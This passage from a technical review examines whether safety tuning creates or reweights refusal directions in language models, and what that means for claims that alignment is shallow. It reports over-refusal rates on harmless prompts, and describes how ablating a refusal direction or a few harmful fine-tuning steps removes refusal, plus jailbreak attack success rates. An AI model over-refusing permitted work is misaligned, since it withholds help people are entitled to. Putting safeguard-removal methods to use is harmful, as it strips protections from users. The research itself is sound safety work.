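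The results for the supervised Llama are mixed. Adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model, but removing the direction had no effect. Du and colleagues suggest that the supervised model refuses readily and that DPO later reduced this tendency. That is plausible, but the supervised and final models come from separate projects, so we can't attribute the difference between them to DPO. A random vector of the same length would have been a useful control, since a model that refuses readily might do so after any disturbance.

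The addition results also depend on the vector's length, because the experiment added each model's difference vector at full length. If tuning had only lengthened the vector, the base version would push in the right direction but too weakly. Removal depends only on direction, so the removal results (0.95 for Llama and 0.87 for Gemma) are better evidence that the direction changed than the addition results (0.08 and 0.09).

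In the same experiment, however, the supervised model's direction worked well in the final model. Adding it produced refusals on 98% of harmless requests, and removing it cut refusals of harmful ones to 36%. Two teams had tuned the same base model separately and arrived at largely interchangeable directions. This would be a surprising coincidence if tuning created the direction from nothing. More likely, something in the base model led both runs to similar directions.

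The refusal direction could have formed from the words of a refusal. Labunets measured how a small training step on the first token of a refusal would move the activations of the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 1B. At the middle layer used to estimate the refusal direction, the main axis of this movement had an average cosine of 0.56 with that direction, ignoring sign. At the last layer, such a step pushes activations towards the vector that the model uses to output that token, and a base model has such a vector too. Because the model tested had already learned to refuse, the measurement doesn't establish how the direction first formed.

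### Recognising harm and declining to help

A more basic problem with concluding that refusal is new is that the two "refusal directions" may measure different things. Llama's base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so its harmful-minus-harmless difference is mostly an average over prompts it was not about to refuse, and may reflect recognition of harm. The final model refused 98%, so the same subtraction also picks up the preparation of a refusal.

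Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, give good evidence that tuned models distinguish harmfulness from refusal. They looked at harmful requests that a model mistakenly accepted and harmless ones that it mistakenly refused. At the last token of the instruction, activations were grouped by harm, with the accepted harmful requests closer to other harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, they were grouped by what the model was about to do, with the accepted harmful requests closer to other accepted requests.

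Zhao and colleagues took a direction from each position and found that the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

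A commenter on the blog version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" isn't refusing. If the refusal direction makes the model say "No" when a true refusal would be to decline the question, it may represent refusal words more than a decision to decline. The reply accepts much of this and describes "refusal direction" as a functional label. The results for harmful requests also fit the objection, since adding the refusal direction moved the model's answer to "No" when it was asked whether a request about making a bomb could cause harm.

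Other work on tuned models finds that the separation depends on the layer. *Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimated a recognition axis and an execution axis in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The cosine between them was near −0.9 in early layers and approached that of random vectors in deep ones. The early figure may be partly an artefact, because calculating the execution axis involves subtracting the same harmful-minus-harmless difference that defines the recognition axis. The deep-layer result has some independent support, since *HARC* (2026) also finds that the harmfulness and refusal directions of Llama 3.1 8B diverge most in late layers.

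To connect this to tuning, one needs base models as well. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For recognition, they trained linear classifiers to tell harmful from harmless prompts using what each attention or MLP part adds to the residual stream. For refusal, they converted the residual stream at each depth into scores $z$ for the next token, as though the network ended there, and compared a set of refusal tokens $\mathcal{R}$ with a set of compliance tokens $\mathcal{C}$:

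$$\mathrm{RES} = \log\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r} - \log\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c}$$

The score is the log of the ratio of the refusal tokens' probability to the compliance tokens' probability. If an MLP raises the refusal tokens from 10% to 40% and lowers the compliance tokens from 40% to 10%, the score rises from −1.39 to 1.39, so the MLP contributes 2.77. Weng and colleagues averaged these contributions over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones.

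Tuning did not consistently improve harm recognition, but the MLPs' contribution to refusal grew in all 18 pairs. The median share of their positive contributions made in the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%. On harmful prompts, the MLPs in base models favoured refusal tokens only 1.1 times as strongly as they favoured 16 sets of unrelated tokens. In tuned models, the ratio was 4.2.

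The base and tuned models in each pair got different prompt formats, but the increase persisted in all six pairs that the team retested with identical input. Tuning therefore seems to produce most of the link from harm to refusal, but little of the ability to recognize harm. The test provides little evidence about whether tuning adds new directions, because the score only measures movement towards words that the base model could already write.

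### How much an angle or a classifier can establish

Directions for recognising harm usually transfer much better than directions for refusing. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted a harm direction in small base models from four families and used it to classify prompts in the tuned versions. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. For Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.2, the base and tuned directions were 17 to 39 degrees apart, and using the base direction instead of the tuned one lowered AUROC by at most 0.01.

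Gemma 3 was the exception. The base and tuned models' directions were 73 degrees apart, and AUROC fell from 0.98 with the tuned direction to 0.92 with the base direction. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the base direction flagged 17.5% of harmful prompts, while the tuned direction flagged 75%. Fine-tuning can evidently change how some models recognize harmful prompts a good deal.

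But Llorente-Saguer also compared two directions at the same layer of a single tuned model, one built from the highest activations across the prompt and the other read at the end of the template. The angle between them was about 73 degrees, a cosine of 0.29, with no difference in training. Du and colleagues took the refusal directions for the base and final Llama models from different positions in the template, so some of the low cosine could come from this choice. The choice can't fully explain the failed transfer, because in Gemma 2 9B both directions came from the last position and the base model's direction still had little effect.

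High classification scores can also be misleading. Maruyama and Pace (2026), in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, tracked harm directions through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Their classifier scored very well even near the start of pretraining, when the model had learned almost nothing. It relied on the vocabulary and format of the prompts, and early scores fell towards chance only when the harmful and harmless prompts closely matched in structure. Showing that a base model "already recognises harm" requires this kind of matched test or a causal one.

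Maruyama and Pace also ran a causal test. Harm directions from late pretraining modestly affected refusal in the final model, and directions from any post-training checkpoint affected it much more. Adding these directions sometimes made the model refuse almost everything, but subtracting them lowered refusals only a little. Maruyama and Pace infer that recognising harm is one of several inputs to refusal. The supervised Llama showed the same asymmetry with the base direction, as expected if that direction mainly represented harm.

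In Olmo, the harm direction turned more between the base model and the supervised stage than at any other point in training. Maruyama and Pace leave open whether the whole activation space rotated. In Llama 3.1 8B, the truthfulness direction hardly moved, so a rotation of the whole space is unlikely to explain the change in the refusal direction.

### Old directions in a new mixture

Forward transfer can fail even when fine-tuning adds no new direction, as an invented example shows. Suppose the base model has one axis for recognising harm and another, at right angles, for declining. Harmless prompts sit at (0, 0), and either model refuses a prompt when its value on the declining axis is at least 3. In the base model, every harmful prompt has 4 on the harm axis. A fifth of them also have 5 on the declining axis, so the model refuses those, and the rest have 0. The average difference between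 harmful and harmless prompts is therefore (4, 1).

After tuning, every harmful prompt sits at (1, 10) by the end of the template, where the model is preparing its reply. The cosine between the two differences is

$$\frac{4 \times 1 + 1 \times 10}{\sqrt{17}\,\sqrt{101}} = 0.34$$

These are the results of the transfer tests:

| Direction | Change | Model and prompt | Declining axis afterwards | Refuses? |
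|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | added | tuned, harmless | 1 | no |
| Tuned | added | tuned, harmless | 10 | yes |
| Base | removed | tuned, harmful | 9.2 | yes |
| Tuned | removed | tuned, harmful | 0 | no |
| Tuned | added | base, harmless | 10 | yes |
| Tuned | removed | base, harmful and refused | −0.3 | no |

The first four rows match the pattern for the final Llama and for Gemma. The last two match what Kissane and colleagues found when they used Gemma's chat direction in the base model. In the example, tuning only reweights an existing axis, making it active on more prompts and more strongly. The example leaves out the 59% of harmless requests that Llama's base model refused when given its own direction. Later layers that turn recognition of harm into refusal could explain those refusals.

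Now suppose that tuning puts the 10 on a third axis that the base model never used, and that the tuned model refuses when this third number is high. Harmful prompts then sit at (1, 0, 10). Forward transfer fails as before. But removing the tuned direction from the base model would leave its refused prompts at 5 on the declining axis, so the base model would still refuse them. Backward removal can therefore distinguish the two cases that forward transfer can't.

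By this standard, the results for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B favour reuse, and those for LLaMA 1 7B suggest a larger change. Gemma 2 2B's refusal direction can be partly rebuilt from base-model features, which is also consistent with reuse. For Llama 3.1 8B, where forward transfer failed most clearly, Du and colleagues ran the refusal tests only forward, so its low cosine remains compatible with either reuse or a larger change. Backward removal can also mislead, because a base model that starts producing nonsense stops using refusal phrases too, so someone has to read the replies to rule this out.

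These tests all assume that a single direction captures refusal in each model. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) studied refusal in general contexts, beyond refusals triggered by safety training, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, and found that even five directions together did not fully capture it. If refusal occupies several dimensions, a base model and its tuned version could yield different directions from the same subspace, which existed before tuning, and the cosine between them could be near zero. A fairer test than comparing two vectors would be to check whether the tuned model's direction lies within a subspace estimated from the base model's refusals, provided that the base model refuses often enough to estimate one.

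## What the measurements imply for the claim that alignment is shallow

Researchers call alignment training "shallow" or "superficial" when they mean any of at least four things:

- The format claim: tuning mainly teaches a style of answering and selects abilities that the model gained in pretraining.
- The token-depth claim: tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply.
- The few-components claim: refusal depends on a small part of the network.
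- The easily-undone claim: a little further training removes refusal.

These claims have different evidence behind them, and whether tuning created a direction bears on some of them much more than on others.

### Format and existing abilities

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced the format claim in *LIMA* as the "superficial alignment hypothesis". They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a few examples should be enough to align it. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

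LIMA was hardly a test of refusal. Only 13 of its 1,000 training examples had harmful prompts, and the model responded safely to just 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent. LIMA-style tuning can even make a model more harmful. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base version of Llama-2 7B gave harmful replies to 66% of a set of harmful questions, rising to 84% after this tuning.

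*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) took a chat model's answers to 1,000 prompts and checked how its base model ranked each token, given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", but they also included "sorry" and "cannot".

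High agreement of this kind is weak evidence about refusal, because the base model sees everything the chat model has already written. Suppose a refusal has 325 tokens and the base model disagrees only on the first. The agreement is 99.7%, but the base model might have answered the request if it had written the response on its own.

Lin and colleagues' other experiment is more persuasive. They gave base models a system prompt and three worked examples, without any training, and the models became much better assistants. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this prompt cut Llama-2 7B's harmful replies from 66% to 7%. The base model evidently already had most of what it needed to refuse direct harmful requests.

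Chen and colleagues also tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They froze all the base model's transformer layers and trained only an addition to the output matrix, which turns the last layer's activations into scores for the next token. They trained this addition to match the chat model's predictions. On Llama-2 7B, this removed all the harmful replies, as Meta's full chat tuning did. Accuracy on maths problems rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat model.

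This is an artificial case of "new readers". It shows that a new readout is enough to make the model refuse these questions, but it doesn't show that Meta's tuning worked this way. The questions were also direct, which makes them the easiest to refuse. The change isn't small in every sense, since Llama-2's output matrix has 131 million entries (32,000 tokens by 4,096 dimensions).

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that nothing ties "superficial" to the output layer. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance using the model:

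$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training data or an adapter. The hypothesis is then that, with a pretrained model available, many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one. Nobody can compute the minimum program length, so every measurement is an upper bound.

A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on school-level maths. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed much longer programs to reach its best performance, about 5 million bits on maths and 25 million on following instructions. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond 10,000 bits made almost no difference. A short program can therefore reach good performance even if the best performance needs a long one, which also answers the objection by Raghavendra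 and colleagues and by Lambert that performance keeps improving with more fine-tuning data.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test refusal, but under their definition, creating a direction can be more superficial than reweighting old ones, so the format claim is only loosely connected to the question about directions. For example, an update to one matrix in Llama 3.1 8B could read one input direction and write one entirely new output direction. Storing both vectors takes 2 × 4,096 numbers, or about 131,000 bits at 16 bits each. Storing a separate scale for each of the 65,536 features in a dictionary takes about 1,049,000 bits.

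*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) tests for shallow alignment differently, by switching off the attention heads most important for reasoning. (An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention layer.) It reports that this damaged performance on reasoning tasks but left safety almost unchanged, and concludes that refusal doesn't rely on reasoning. However, the paper also notes that the safety task was much easier, and performance on an easy task would probably drop less from the same damage, whatever mechanism the model used.

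### The first few tokens

The main evidence in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) comes from fixing the opening words of a model's reply. The base version of Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful instructions, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model can already continue a refusal, so tuning could produce most refusals just by making the opening words more likely.

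To check whether real chat models work like this, Qi and colleagues gave each chat model and its base model the same harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between their predictions at every token. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. When they started the chat models' replies with harmful text, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as that text grew longer.

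The proposed explanation is that training doesn't teach the model to do anything else. People who write example refusals don't start with a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that the updates from late tokens become negligible, in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, when the base model is nearly certain of every late token. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on a token that the model gives probability $p$ is $-\log p$, and its derivative with respect to that token's score is $-(1-p)$. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, training pushes that word's score up with a strength of 0.99. If it gives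 a later word a probability of 0.99, the strength is only 0.01.

Real base models are less certain than that. In measurements on Llama-2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening and settled at around 0.5. The push on a typical late token would then be about half its maximum, and a refusal has many late tokens. The missing training examples that Qi and colleagues describe therefore seem at least as important. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different gradient argument, that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction.

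Newer training methods show that token depth depends on how the model is trained. Qi and colleagues themselves trained on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made the tuned and base models differ at later tokens too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe reply. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after DPO in stages. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before deciding. The difference that training makes is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards.

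Models can also recognise harm long after they have stopped acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the template tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and reads the activations there. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart as they went on, and activations at the inserted tokens separated them much more clearly than activations at the reply's own tokens. This fits the earlier finding that recognising harm and declining to help are partly separate. Tuning may affect only the first few tokens of the output even when the model can still recognise harm much later in the reply.

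Even in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, the activation at the first thinking token predicts fairly well whether the model will eventually refuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four of these models, including Olmo 3 7B Think and GPT-OSS-20B. A linear classifier given only that activation predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, while a classifier given the token's text did little better than chance.

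Ri and colleagues then cut off the thinking at various points and sampled several final answers from each point. If a share $q$ of the answers are refusals, their measure of variation is $4q(1-q)$, which is 1 for an even split. It was below 0.2 after a fifth of the thinking, about what one gets when 95% of the answers agree. So whether the model will refuse is usually settled early in the thinking, even when the answer comes late. The experiment included no base models, so it doesn't establish how much of this effect is due to tuning.

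The measurements in earlier sections don't test the token-depth claim. Most of the refusal directions came from the template tokens just before the reply, where the change should be largest if the claim is true. The claim fits equally well with a new direction at that position or an old one made stronger there. Testing it would require repeating the comparison at, for example, the 5th, 20th and 100th tokens of the same harmful reply in both models.

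### A small part of the network

Removing a single direction stopped most refusals in the chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar concentration among neurons. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to follow instructions, then used DPO to make them safer. They ranked neurons by how much their activations differed before and after DPO on the same text. Then, as the pre-DPO model generated each token, they replaced the activations of its top-ranked neurons with those from the safer model.

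Replacing about 20,000 neurons, or 3% to 6% of the total, recovered over 90% of the safety gain. Replacing the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. Many of the neurons important for safety also mattered for helpfulness, but safety and helpfulness required different activations from them.

This study is especially useful here because its training method multiplied each neuron's activation by a learned factor and left the original weights alone, so no neuron could acquire a new output vector. Safety tuning by reweighting is therefore possible in practice, at least at the level of neurons, although a rescaled sum of old vectors can still point in a new direction. The result also shows that "few" is ambiguous, since 5% of the neurons is a small share but amounts to 20,000 neurons.

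Concentration, like token depth, depends partly on how the model is trained. *NeuronGuard* (2026) trains a classifier to find the neurons that carry most of the safety signal, suppresses them during fine-tuning so that other neurons have to carry it, and repeats the search at intervals. Safety can also be concentrated without being separable from other abilities. Ponkshe and colleagues found no subspace of the weights that they could protect or remove without affecting those abilities, which is compatible with one direction in the activations controlling refusal.

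### How quickly further training removes it

The best-known evidence that safety fine-tuning is easily undone also comes from Qi and colleagues. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2 7B on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens of the response, where the loss and the gradients were also largest.

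In this experiment, the token-depth claim helps explain why refusal was so easy to undo. Qi and colleagues support that link by showing that safety lasts longer under harmful fine-tuning when the training objective limits changes to the model's predictions for the first tokens. But the speed alone doesn't show that safety tuning is unusually fragile, because six steps might also remove a model's habit of opening with "Certainly!", or any other behaviour that depends on one or two tokens. A fair test would train the same model to drop several learned behaviours and compare how long each one lasts.

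Refusal can also return quickly. When Chen, Perin and colleagues attached their trained output layer to a model that had lost its safety tuning, the model recovered 88% of the lost alignment with no drop in general knowledge. The layer can be stored separately, so a change that is superficial by their definition can also be easy to restore.

### From the measurements to the four claims

The table gives the bearing of each kind of result on each claim. A dash means that the result leaves the claim untouched.

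| Result | Format | Token depth | Few components | Easily undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement between partitions | – | – | – | – |
| Unmatched features beyond the seed baseline | weakens slightly | – | – | – |
| Verified chat-only features | weakens somewhat | supports slightly | supports slightly | – |
| Refusal rebuilt from base features | supports | – | supports slightly | – |
| Intruder dimensions | – | – | depends on training method | – |
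| Failed forward transfer | weakens slightly | – | – | – |

Partition scores provide no evidence on whether alignment is shallow, because stretching an existing axis can regroup the prompts in the same way as adding a new one. Grouping the prompts at successive tokens of a reply could test how far into the reply alignment extends, but the studies covered earlier grouped each prompt only once.

Verified chat-only features are the best evidence against the format claim, but that evidence is mixed. In Gemma 2 2B, some of these features distinguish reasons for refusing, which seems to go beyond style. Others respond to the length of answer the user wants, so a direction can be new and still concern format. Many chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, which fits the token-depth claim. A small share of the dictionary also closed half of the early gap between the two models' predictions,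 which suggests that the difference between the models is somewhat concentrated.

The reuse result for Gemma supports the format claim because 64 features from the base model's dictionary were enough to rebuild a direction that controlled refusal. The failure of forward transfer is only weak evidence against the claim, because a new mixture of old directions would also make transfer fail.

Intruder dimensions are mostly a sign of low-rank training. They also describe only the weights, and even if fine-tuning changes the weights in many directions, a single direction in the activations can still control refusal.

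The last column is empty because none of these measurements involves training the tuned model further.

### Two cases

The last column can't be inferred, as two hypothetical models show. Both refuse when a refusal score reaches 10. Before tuning, 1,000 old features each contribute 0.005 on harmful prompts, for a score of 5, so both models comply.

In the first model, tuning quadruples the contribution of every old feature, so the score rises to 20. This is pure reweighting, which fits the format claim well. But deleting any 100 of the features leaves the score at 18, so the model still refuses. Someone would have to delete more than half of them to make it comply. If each step of harmful fine-tuning lowers the score by 0.1, the score falls below 10 after 101 steps.

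In the second model, tuning leaves the old features unchanged and adds one direction that the base model never used on any text. This direction adds 6 to the score, bringing it to 11. Every test for creation would come out positive, but removing the direction returns the score to 5. The same harmful fine-tuning takes only 11 steps.

The second model's safety tuning is deeper in that it adds a new direction, but much shallower in that it is easier to remove. The number of training steps needed to remove the tuning depends on the margin above the threshold, which is 10 in the first model and 1 in the second, and not on whether the direction is new or how widely the features are spread. If the margins were swapped, the second model's tuning would be the harder one to remove.

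Spreading refusal over many features protects it against deletion but doesn't by itself protect it against training, because a gradient step can adjust all 1,000 contributions at once. Overlap with useful abilities might protect it against training, because ordinary training data could keep strengthening the features that harmful examples weaken.

Real models match these two cases only partly. The safety-neuron study is close to the first case, since its training could only rescale neurons and the effect was spread over thousands of them, but it didn't test how long the effect lasted. Removing the refusal direction from a chat model resembles the second case, except that the direction may have existed before safety fine-tuning.

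### Three ways of training the same base models

The most direct evidence that the training recipe shapes refusal comes from Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways, with matched hyperparameters:

- Supervised fine-tuning on example responses.
- Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, where the response first explains why the request is safe or harmful.
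- ORPO, a preference method similar to DPO.

Each cell in the next table has three percentages: attack success on 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, attack success on 420 prompts from StrongREJECT (direct requests and six kinds of disguise), and refusals of 250 harmless prompts that look suspicious.

| Base model | Untuned | Supervised | Reasoning-augmented | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
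| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5 / 65.5 / 6.0 | 47.8 / 34.3 / 59.6 | 45.3 / 6.7 / 42.8 | 21.8 / 1.2 / 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.1 / 72.1 / 0.4 | 44.2 / 31.0 / 36.0 | 38.6 / 7.9 / 0.8 | 3.4 / 0.0 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 / 33.3 / 17.2 | 35.3 / 7.4 / 62.4 | 36.6 / 4.3 / 24.0 | 18.8 / 3.8 / 32.0 |

ORPO had the lowest attack success in all six comparisons, although its lead over reasoning-augmented training on StrongREJECT was negligible for Qwen. These figures contradict a summary in the paper's appendix, which lists reasoning-augmented training as having the strongest reduction. Supervised fine-tuning led to the most refusals of harmless prompts in every model.

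However, the training data differed between runs. The supervised and reasoning-augmented runs used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO also needs rejected responses, so its run used 11,179 prompts matched to BeaverTails. With the same batch size and three passes through the data, the ORPO run had about 262 training steps, compared with 469 for the others, and apparently a much larger share of safety data. Some of ORPO's advantage could come from this difference in data rather than from learning preferences.

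Nguyen and colleagues computed a difference-of-means refusal direction at every layer from 256 pairs of prompts. In all three model families, each training method moved the direction away from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The supervised and ORPO directions stayed closer to each other than either was to the reasoning-augmented one. In Gemma's late layers, for example, their cosine similarity fell only from 0.8 to 0.72. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning installs a distinct kind of refusal computation.

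Another explanation is that the tuned models were about to write different things. After reasoning-augmented training, Gemma and Qwen open with a block of reasoning whether or not the request is harmful, while a model with ordinary supervised training may be about to write "I cannot". That alone could explain a difference between directions read just before the reply. The distance from the base model is also hard to interpret because, as with Du and colleagues' results, the base model's direction may mostly reflect the recognition of harm. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check the directions against a base-model dictionary or remove them from the base model, so their results don't show whether tuning created the directions or reweighted existing ones.

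To find the components responsible, they replaced activations on a harmful prompt with those from a harmless one and measured how far the model's preference between refusal and compliance tokens moved:

$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

$L$ is the difference between the scores of the most likely refusal token and the most likely compliance token. In the paper's convention, a component with a positive $\Delta$ promotes refusal, and one with a negative $\Delta$ suppresses it.

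In Llama, the component with the strongest effect after supervised training was an attention head in layer 30, at −0.33. After reasoning-augmented training it was the MLP in layer 31, at +0.90, while ORPO spread the effect over several MLPs. In Gemma, the components tested after supervised training and ORPO all had similar effects, from +0.24 to +0.47, but after reasoning-augmented training the effects were uneven and MLPs had the largest. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects under all three methods.

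So the claim that refusal depends on a few components can be truer of one fine-tuning recipe than another on the same base model. But the team examined components only in the five layers with the largest effects, and only the top five attention heads, so an even spread among those components doesn't show that refusal is spread over the whole network.

They also tried steering the models towards refusal. In the reasoning-augmented Gemma, steering at the layers where the refusal direction was relatively longest lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 36.0% to 17.2%, with no loss of general knowledge. In the supervised Llama, steering reduced accuracy on knowledge questions from 35.5% to zero. Steering single attention heads achieved little in Gemma and made Llama repeat itself.

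From these results, Nguyen and colleagues propose a trilemma among three goals: refusal that doesn't depend on a few components, safety that can increase without harming capability, and behaviour that small local edits can correct. None of the three methods achieved all of them. This describes the nine tuned models fairly, but it doesn't prove that the goals conflict in general. Two of them do conflict almost by definition, since the more widely refusal is spread, the less any local edit can change it. Nguyen and colleagues also count practical drawbacks outside these goals, such as the extra computation that reasoning-augmented training adds by having the model write out its reasoning.

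The comparison has several other limits. It did not include a copy fine-tuned only on harmless data, so some of the movement in the refusal directions could come from any fine-tuning. The team describes Qwen3 8B as a reasoning model, so its starting point may already have had post-training. In two runs of the same Gemma ORPO model with matched settings, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched between refusal and compliance. Nobody trained the nine models further on harmful or ordinary data, so it is unknown whether ORPO's much lower attack success would last longer than the refusals that supervised training produced.
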